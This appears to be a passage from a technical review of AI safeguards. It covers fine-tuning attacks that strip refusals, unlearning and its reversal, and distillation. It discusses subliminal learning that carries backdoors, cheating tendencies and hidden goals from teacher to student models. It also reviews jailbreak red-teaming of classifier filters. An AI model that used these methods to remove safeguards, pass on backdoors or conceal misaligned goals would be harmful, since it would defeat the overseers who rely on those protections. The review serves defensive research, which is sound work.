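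For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They accepted a setting only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every harmful request but can't give much useful help.

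Answers were scored from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the score also reflected how specific and convincing they were. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack type averaged 0.84, but simply fine-tuning all parameters on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker gains little from a more elaborate method. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

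The hardened models did little better than ordinary ones. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the model trained with it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% without TAR. Some of that drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacks still worked.

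Several of these defences were designed to resist a weaker attacker, so the researchers also tried an attack of at most 64 training steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Against this attack, a defence called Booster, with tuned settings, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The researchers tuned two defences in total, and no version of either brought the score below 0.82 against a full-strength LoRA attack. Such methods might therefore help a company that fine-tunes models for customers whose data contain a few harmful examples, but not a developer who publishes the weights.

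How well a defence appears to resist fine-tuning depends partly on who tests it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which notes that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* also reports developers' tests of their own method. *TamperBench* doesn't show whether that result would hold up under independent testing, because its experiments covered only refusal-based safeguards.

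### Making all fine-tuning difficult

All these defences target particular kinds of harmful training. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, private mask pre-training, that aims to make a model resist fine-tuning on any subject. A short warm-up identifies the 70% of parameters with the largest gradients. The rest of pretraining updates only those parameters, and the others keep their initial random values. The method acts only on gradients, because all the parameters still take part in the forward pass. The developer publishes the weights but keeps secret which parameters were frozen.

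Someone who fine-tunes the published model in the usual way will also change the frozen parameters. The model learned to work with those parameters at fixed values, so changing them should disrupt it. A customer who knows the mask can keep them fixed during fine-tuning.

The mathematical argument for this has a gap. Wang and colleagues claim that any sufficiently small fine-tuning step that moves the frozen parameters raises the pretraining loss on average, because the loss curves upwards in those directions. But pretraining never minimised the loss along the frozen parameters, so the loss usually has a slope there, and for small steps the slope matters more than the curvature. Suppose the pretraining loss is ½*b*² and the frozen parameter *b* is 1. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 on similar data moves *b* to 0.9, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405 despite the upward curve.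 Wang and colleagues concede in their proof sketch that the slope's contribution, the first-order term, has no guaranteed sign. Their claim also concerns only the pretraining loss, while an attacker cares about the new task.

In experiments, the method made fine-tuning less effective but did not prevent it. The table shows the accuracy of a model with about 1.1 billion parameters on four standard language tasks, after all its parameters were fine-tuned without the mask.

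| Task | Private-mask model before fine-tuning | Private-mask model after | Ordinary model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 51% | 76% | 83% |
| Whether two questions match | 39% | 78% | 87% |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Whether one text implies another | 54% | 47% | 54% |

On film reviews, the private-mask model kept more than three quarters of the usual gain. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes didn't remove the gap, but the researchers tried only a few values, and a determined attacker would try more.

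The tests also provide little evidence about whether the method makes the model less capable. The published settings amount to about 164 million tokens of pretraining, or 0.15 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model. Before fine-tuning, models with and without the mask both scored close to chance on several tasks, so neither had much ability to lose. Freezing 30% of the parameters might reduce ability more in a fully trained model.

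Even if it worked at scale, the protection would depend on keeping the mask secret. Any customer who receives the mask could leak it, and the developer could not then replace it in copies already downloaded. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't reliably work out the mask from gradients, but they assume the attacker doesn't know how masking affects the gradients' distribution, which becomes a weaker assumption once the method is public. The method would also hinder a hospital that wanted to adapt the model to medical notes as much as it would hinder someone with harmful aims.

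### Why harmless fine-tuning also weakens safeguards

Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless data usually has no reason to weaken its safeguards, but nothing in the data preserves them. When a step's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, as in the SafeGrad example, the step makes the model less safe, and ordinary training doesn't prevent such conflicts. Each step may do very little damage, but the damage can add up over the thousands of steps in a long run.

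In *TamperBench*, harmless fine-tuning gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average harmfulness score of 0.35. One hardened version scored 0.26, so its defence helped more against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Both figures are close to the worst case because the researchers again chose the settings that did the most harm, so an ordinary customer would usually do less damage.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring back knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares harmless data on the same topic as the forgotten text with harmless data that has similar sentence structure. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, data on the same topic restored nothing, even with long training, while data with similar structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few updates. Another unlearning method, SCRUB, suppressed the keywords sooner than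 gradient ascent but was easier to reverse.

The two-weight example of unlearning suggests why. The penalty suppressed Korean by reducing only the later weight *r*. If a harmless task also needs *r*, training on that task will raise *r* again and bring back the Korean. In a language model, unlearning may weaken the parts that answer a certain form of question, and training on other questions of that form may then strengthen them again. A company that screens customers' training data only for dangerous topics would miss this. Harmless data can't restore knowledge in this way if the model never had it.

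### Steering a model that has changed

A steering vector can stop fitting the model when its weights change. As in the earlier refusal example, a vector *v* with strength α changes what a later layer reads along a direction *w* by α(*w* · *v*), which equals

α‖*w*‖‖*v*‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and *v*. Fine-tuning can turn *w* while *v* stays the same. If the two were perfectly aligned, a turn of 20 degrees would reduce the effect by only 6%. If they were 80 degrees apart, the same turn could take them to 100 degrees and reverse the effect.

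By this reasoning, the intended effect of a well-chosen vector should survive light fine-tuning better than its side effects. A vector for JSON output might still produce JSON even if its small effect on refusals changed direction. Fine-tuning can also change how strongly a vector acts. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so if fine-tuning doubled the typical size of the activations, the same vector would have about half its former influence.

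The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Glass and colleagues, in which two of five steered models drifted back towards their old behaviour. The steering was in those models' weights during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could counteract it. This can't happen if the host adds a steering vector only after fine-tuning, but the vector must still work on activations that fine-tuning has changed. If the vector came from contrastive activation addition, the host can recompute it for each fine-tuned model using only forward passes on the original text pairs.

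Probes have the same problem because they also depend on a particular model's activations. After fine-tuning, a harmful prompt that used to score above the probe's threshold may score below it.

A filter that reads text doesn't depend on the model's activations, so fine-tuning the model doesn't change how the filter classifies a given answer. But fine-tuning can change the answers themselves, and a model might learn to express harmful content in a form that the filter has rarely encountered. Hossain and colleagues also cite work in which training data that passed a host's checks taught a model harmful behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering study, the research group EleutherAI considers refusal training and input filters plausibly effective only when people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. A host that offers fine-tuning meets that condition,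 but it has to test its filters on the fine-tuned model's answers as well as on the customer's training data.

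## Distillation into another model

Fine-tuning starts from the safeguarded model's weights, so it can recover whatever the safeguard left in them. In distillation, a student model trains only on the teacher's outputs, so it should not learn knowledge that is in the teacher's weights but never appears in those outputs. This depends, however, on the student's starting weights and on how much of the teacher's output it is trained on.

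### Text, probabilities and starting weights

A student model can train on the teacher's text, which gives it one chosen token at each position. It can also train to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens, usually by minimising KL divergence. The probabilities carry far more information. If a hidden trait raises the probability of one token from 1.0% to 1.2%, the change is immediately visible in the probabilities, but detecting it reliably in text would take roughly 10,000 samples from the same position. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats the transfer of hidden biases as expected with full probabilities and surprising with text.

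The table gives a typical use for each combination of training signal and starting weights.

| Student's starting weights | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the teacher's | A competitor trains its own model on a hosted model's answers | A developer trains a new, smaller model to match a large one |
| Shared with the teacher | A developer fine-tunes a base model on data written by another version of it | A developer copies the effect of a prompt into the same model's weights |

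A student whose weights are unrelated to the teacher's may be randomly initialized or separately pretrained. If it was separately pretrained, it may already have the knowledge that the teacher's developer wanted to remove.

### A fresh student of an unlearned teacher

In a method called Unlearn-and-Distill, Lee and colleagues first applied gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU to small language and arithmetic models. They then trained a randomly initialised student of the same design to match the unlearned teacher's probabilities on the original pretraining data, including the forget data. In relearning tests, the students recovered the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

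The earlier two-weight example suggests why. Unlearning left the teacher's early weight almost intact, but a fresh student starts with two small weights, so its output is already close to 0 and it can match the teacher without developing a large early weight.

The teacher must suppress the ability well, however. The original arithmetic model scored about 87% both on addition and subtraction and on multiplication and division. Entropy maximisation reduced these scores to 80% and 1.3%, and RMU to 62% and 6.8%. The student of the RMU model resisted relearning better than its teacher but less well than the other students. In a forum post about the paper, Lee and colleagues attribute this student's lower resistance to weak suppression in the teacher, which lets some of the capability "leak through".

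Unlearn-and-Distill reduces the need for labels more than the need for computing. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. But each student trained for as many steps as the original model, so the method is most attractive to developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one.

### UNDO and partly noised students

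To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), gives the student the starting weights

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where θ is the unlearned model's weights and *N* is a set of random initial weights. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old model to replace, and β scales the noise. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a random value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. Setting both α and β to 1 gives a completely fresh network. The damaged model then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on retain data, or completes one pass through the pretraining data.

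At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. With about 30% of the retraining compute, it achieved half as much improvement over ordinary unlearning. A commenter on Lee and colleagues' post called this "brutally expensive" and had hoped for near-perfect resistance at 1%. The researchers replied that better distillation techniques might reduce the compute needed.

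The evidence from a more realistic test is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP biology and cybersecurity tests. They shrank the weights by a quarter, added no noise, and distilled on 0.015% as much text as was used in the original pretraining. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled too briefly.

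A partly damaged student also still resembles its teacher. If β is 0, every weight keeps its sign and its size relative to the others. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a theory in which a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's traits, even from unrelated data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

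Anthropic's alignment blog described an example of subliminal learning in which a teacher model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way, though at the time the researchers had seen the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, restate a theorem from the original work. It holds that a small enough gradient step on any teacher output moves such a student towards the teacher. Suppose the student starts at θ₀ and the teacher is at θ₀ + δ. If *g* is the gradient of some output, the two models' outputs differ by about *g* · δ. With a squared-error loss, one training step changes the student's weights by

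η(*g* · δ)*g*

The dot product of this change with δ is η(*g* · δ)², which can't be negative, whatever the training text is about. For example, if δ is (1, 2), *g* is (1, 1) and η is 0.1, the student moves by (0.3, 0.3). If the second weight controls a preference for owls, that preference becomes slightly stronger, although the output the student copied had nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

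In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a system prompt such as "You love cats", had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of them. The prompt shifted the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar one. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers almost completely stopped the preference from transferring. The preference still transferred when the researchers steered the teacher along the direction instead of prompting it.

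The student learned the direction even when the researchers steered the teacher with a random vector, which produced no recognisable trait. A steering vector that exists only in the serving code can therefore end up in another model's weights. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with low-rank adapters such as LoRA and adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced it in a 160-million-parameter model without either, so avoiding them is not a reliable defence.

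### Skills and backdoors

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning can transfer more than preferences. The student models trained on word lists, answers to general instructions or number sequences, all filtered to remove obvious references to the task. The table shows the paper's best main result for each task.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
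|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random neural network (share of variance explained) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear rule |
| Counting letters | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model |
| Answering in French when the prompt has a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a male name |
| Trying to cheat in a chess environment | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |

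The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The students learned the rule from numbers alone, with no names or French. In the chess test, a steering vector caused the teacher's tendency to cheat, so this is another run-time effect that ended up in a student's weights.

Letter counting transferred through ordinary text, but the other students in the table trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and their probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues used text to teach the random-network task, the student learned the answer format, but its answers explained none of the variance. The backdoor transferred through text, but it took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

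A steering vector doesn't fully account for these skills. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one directly for the random-network task, and it did about as well as the student on ordinary test inputs (0.39 against 0.38). When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. In several tests, transfer was stronger when they trained only the attention layers, which isn't standard practice.

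Even one-word answers can transfer part of a skill from one model to another. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a private version of a small public model to write better code. They then found everyday prompts on which the public model was almost equally likely to choose either of two ordinary words, so that a slight change in the weights could reverse the choice. They collected 5,664 one-word answers from the private model and trained a copy of the public model on them. The copy solved 51.2% of a set of coding problems, compared with 45.9% for a control trained on the same words matched to the wrong prompts. The gain was similar when they fine-tuned all the parameters. A company that hosts a private version of a public model may therefore reveal some of that version's training through answers that no content filter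 would block.

### How much the shared starting point matters

Subliminal learning is much weaker when the teacher and student have different starting weights, but it can still occur. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on a Qwen teacher's answers, the student scored 9.5% on counting letters, about the same as its control's 9.3%. Tang, Anand and Paulo ran a much larger search using number sequences from teachers with favourite animals. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students did so, and their median gain was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61.1 points.

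This weakens a proposal in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the researchers behind Unlearn-and-Distill. The account suggests distilling a model that only pretends to be aligned into a fresh network, in the hope that the student learns the aligned behaviour but not the hidden goals. The argument relies on earlier evidence that hidden traits transfer only when the teacher and student share starting weights. Fresh weights still seem a sensible precaution, but the developer would have to test the student for the unwanted trait.

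Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, add a penalty during distillation when training moves the student too far along a known trait's direction. This lowered the rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss on the main task. Egan and colleagues look for traits that the developer hasn't identified. They fine-tune the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and search for a change shared by all the resulting models. This method recovered hidden animal preferences, but it depends on the trait transferring more consistently than any useful skill.

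### Whether an unlearned teacher leaks

Subliminal learning raises the question of whether an unlearned teacher could pass on its suppressed knowledge. Lee and colleagues show how an ordinary teacher can leak knowledge through harmless text. Suppose a developer doesn't want a student to learn that a company has a data centre in one city, and removes every sentence that gives its location. A harmless sentence about the company's data centre in another city remains. When predicting the city's name in that sentence, a teacher that has learned both locations will give both cities a high probability, and the student can learn the forbidden location from those probabilities. In a preliminary test on children's stories, filtering the distillation data without unlearning the teacher was ineffective, although it worked better in the English and Korean experiment.

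Unlearning the teacher first may solve this problem, but only if it changes the teacher's predictions on harmless text too. A commenter on the post suspected that RMU mostly adds noise when text looks harmful and otherwise leaves predictions unchanged, and was about 60% confident that an RMU teacher would therefore still leak. The researchers guessed that small differences on harmless text were important, but they hadn't tested this.

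Nobody appears to have published a direct test of such leakage from an unlearned or ablated teacher. The teachers in the subliminal-learning experiments showed their trait or skill when asked, whereas an unlearned teacher suppresses it. Leakage is still of some concern when the student starts from an ancestor of the teacher. If a developer trains a base model on virology, unlearns the virology and then distils the result into the original base model, δ includes both what the teacher learned and the changes that hide it. Training the student on the teacher's harmless outputs could transfer some of both. An ablated teacher should be safer because deleted parameters can't affect its outputs, but knowledge that had leaked into the remaining parameters might still reach the student. Relearning tests on students trained only with harmless text could help settle the question.

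### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

Distillation can also make a student less safe than it was before. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller models from the same families. The students already refused most harmful requests. They were trained on harmless instructions, with both reference answers and the teacher's probabilities as targets. The table shows the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded, depending on whether training used chat templates, the special markers that separate user messages from answers.

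| Student | Before distillation | After, without chat templates | After, with chat templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Distillation probably weakened safety because the teacher had no harmful requests to refuse, so its outputs gave the student no refusals to copy. Training could also weaken the student's own refusals, as harmless fine-tuning often does. Distillation did much more damage than ordinary fine-tuning with chat templates for Llama (39.8% against 22.5%), but about the same for Qwen. An obvious remedy is to include some harmful prompts and train the student on the teacher's refusals.

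The combination of the student's and teacher's formats seems to matter more than the student's format alone, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. Only 13.4% of harmful requests succeeded when they used the chat template for the Llama student but not its teacher, and 11.4% when they used it for the teacher alone. Gemma also did best when the two formats differed. Perhaps a mismatch makes the student learn less from its teacher.

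### Copying a prompt into the weights

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses distillation to make the effect of a run-time instruction permanent. The teacher is a model prompted to respond as if it had never known about Harry Potter, and the student is the same model without the prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's raw scores for the teacher's most likely next tokens. For Harry Potter, training needed only 100 questions about the books, without answers, plus 100 unrelated examples to protect general ability. Afterwards, words such as "Unfortunately" replaced Harry Potter terms among the student's most likely first words.

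Because the student doesn't need the instruction, a user can't remove or override it. But the student started with weights that contained the knowledge, and DUET trains only the student's outputs. In the oracle-matching experiment, a model that matched the oracle's outputs almost perfectly could still relearn quickly, so DUET probably suppresses the knowledge without removing it. A student trained from scratch might resist relearning better, but it would need far more than 200 examples to learn everything else.

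*Divergence Decoding* (2026) does something similar with a more complicated run-time method. It uses two auxiliary models to adjust the main model's token scores, then trains the main model to reproduce the adjusted probabilities on forget data, so the developer no longer has to run three models for every request.

### Making outputs poor teaching material

A host can also use steering to make its answers less useful to someone who wants to copy the model. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) steer answers only for users flagged by a separate detector. Their steering vectors produce awkward styles of reasoning, such as dense jargon, irrelevant digressions, or wrong approaches that the model later corrects. The host switches styles between requests to make the defence harder to recognise. In their tests, the answers mostly remained correct, but student models from several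 families learned less from them. The method takes little compute to run, whereas some earlier defences needed a second model to help choose each token.

The defence doesn't require the competitor's student to share the teacher's starting weights, because the unhelpful style is visible in the text. The competitor could rewrite the answers in a cleaner style, although that would add to the cost. The defence also depends on the detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but don't test. An honest user flagged by mistake would unknowingly get worse explanations.

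### What a student learns from a safeguarded model

A safeguard applied at inference can pass into a student model's weights if it changes the answers the student trains on, as steering, system prompts and adjusted token scores all do. Switching off a module in the teacher has much the same effect on the student as deleting it, provided the module stays off while the teacher generates all the training data.

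When an output filter blocks an answer, the student model has nothing to copy. A student trained from scratch then doesn't learn the dangerous material, but it doesn't learn to refuse requests for it either. A separately pretrained student keeps whatever dangerous knowledge it already had. The student can learn to refuse only if the filter returns a written refusal and that refusal stays in the training data. If the host instead sends flagged requests to a weaker model, the student learns from the weaker model's answers.

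A filter also leaves the teacher's knowledge active when the teacher answers permitted questions. In Zhang, Jing and colleagues' experiment, answers about everyday choices were enough to pass on some coding skill. So even if a filter blocked every answer about virology, a student with the same ancestor as the teacher might still learn some virology from the other answers.

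## Hostile prompts and information supplied in the prompt

Someone who can only send text to a hosted model can still keep trying prompts until one, called a jailbreak, gets past its safeguards. The host has to stop every attempt if the weights still hold dangerous knowledge, but if training has removed that knowledge, the user has to find it elsewhere and put it in the prompt.

### Drawing out what the weights still hold

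Refusal training and most penalty-based unlearning leave knowledge in the weights, so a hostile prompt can sometimes bring it out. Shilov and colleagues cite work in which prompts bypassed refusals or recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly erased. Zhong and colleagues cite similar attacks that recovered hazardous abilities from models treated with RMU. Training covers only some of the ways to ask for something, and an unusual prompt may not be among them.

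A model's refusals alone can be weak against people who try to defeat them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model on a collection of jailbreak attempts, and without any filter it refused only 14% of them. It would presumably refuse a much larger share of ordinary harmful requests, since the jailbreak attempts were designed to get past refusals.

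Some trained changes withstand a direct request for the unwanted behavior, as GRAFT did when the prompt told the model to cheat. But that test used a plain instruction, with no search for a prompt that would make the model cheat.

### The red-teaming record of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written constitution. Sharma and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. They worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

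According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to, but only because a software fault had let participants receive some text after the classifier had flagged it. A model's host therefore has to test the serving code as well as the classifier.

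The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, in which no people adapted their attacks to the new classifiers. The best evidence of robustness therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version with a tolerable refusal rate and running cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first generation. The 2025 paper reports none, so it was presumably found in a different round of testing.

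Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. They compared this design with three others, using eight questions in each round. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

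| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

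Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. It took 30 hours to find and wasn't universal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic and includes any correct refusals, so the rate for harmless requests can't be much higher.

The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. The counts don't distinguish the last three systems at all. The improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare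 their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the rate for their own version of the older design was only 0.073%.

A bounty programme can also miss what more capable attackers would find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak may still give the attacker poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less, so a host can't rely on poor answers to limit the harm from a jailbreak.

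### What government testers have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards before and after release. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, an increase of about 40 times, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government summary of the institute's first report on AI trends. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and a few hours of skilled work is a small obstacle to a well-funded group.

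In a review of its work in 2025, AISI reported that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, it announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

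Claude Fable 5 had a stronger record when Anthropic launched it in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, AISI and other organisations had also found none, although AISI had made some progress.

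Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model adds a test on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The runs made no attempt to disguise the forbidden task, so the test measures how well the classifiers recognise open hacking, not hacking that someone tries to hide. The classifiers also took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, and the model may have done work useful to an attacker by then.

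Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls because of the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these findings are correct, the bypass worked but gave an attacker almost nothing new.

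Counting jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to measure danger. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. The scale fits the Amazon case well, though a developer rating its own failures has an interest in the result.

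The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Miami Herald quotes the commerce secretary as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Neither statement gives the hours, success rates or methods an outsider would need to judge the result. Testers aren't assured access either. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without sending it to the institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed AISI.

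### What a prompt can and cannot supply

Removing knowledge protects a model in a different way. A model's answer depends on its weights, the prompt and random token sampling, so information missing from both the weights and the prompt can appear in the answer only by luck. Suppose a company picks a random four-digit code that never appears in the training data. However a user who doesn't know the code phrases the question, each guess from the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the user types the code into the prompt, the model can repeat it.

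Dangerous knowledge is rarely as isolated as a random code. Ordinary chemistry narrows down what a missing procedure could be, and the models trained on filtered Wikipedia still predicted some biology text. How much a prompt can draw out therefore depends on how much of the removed knowledge the remaining data imply.

Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt is easier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had fetched it, even though the filtering had withstood long fine-tuning. Filtering the training data removes facts about a subject but leaves the general ability to read a document and answer questions about it, which the model learns from the rest of the data. The same should be true of gradient routing, since it aims to produce much the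 same model.

A user can reintroduce an unwanted capability through the prompt, a problem that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named "ununlearning". As Zhong and colleagues summarise the argument, the host therefore also needs to filter content. This applies even to a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, because a harmful answer depends on both the weights and the prompt. Removal changes only the weights, so something else has to check what the user adds or what the model writes.

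Zhong and colleagues also use the term for prompts that bring out suppressed knowledge, which is a problem with a different solution. Removing the knowledge more thoroughly would stop those prompts from working, but the model could still use information from a document that the user pastes in.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has some value even without a filter, because a user who already has the dangerous document has less need of the model. But the document may be too technical for the user, and the model could explain it, combine it with other sources or work out why an experiment had failed. Removal therefore helps much less against people who have the facts but can't use them than against people who lack the facts.

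### Searching the web and reasoning back to missing facts

A search tool weakens this protection because the user no longer has to find the document. In response to one request, the model can write the queries, choose among the results and read them. The host can still check the queries and the returned pages, but each may look harmless on its own, so the filter has to check them together.

A capable model might also work out the missing facts. A commenter on a post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could learn continually and re-derive whatever they lacked. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both methods would still help. If a closed model has to read large amounts of virology before it can give dangerous instructions, its host can notice this and step in. Getting a model to work something out is also never easier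 for the attacker than having it recall the answer, because the model may have to process millions of tokens first.

An attacker could need to supply a lot of text. A million-token prompt would hold only a fortieth of the virology text in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter experiment. But an attacker with one narrow goal would need much less, because a few well-chosen papers might cover it.

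Re-deriving missing facts also introduces errors. If a task depends on ten missing facts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. The user Sharma and colleagues worry about can't tell which facts are wrong. But if accuracy on each fact rises to 99%, the model gets all ten right 90% of the time. The protection gained by removing facts could therefore shrink quickly as models become better at reasoning.

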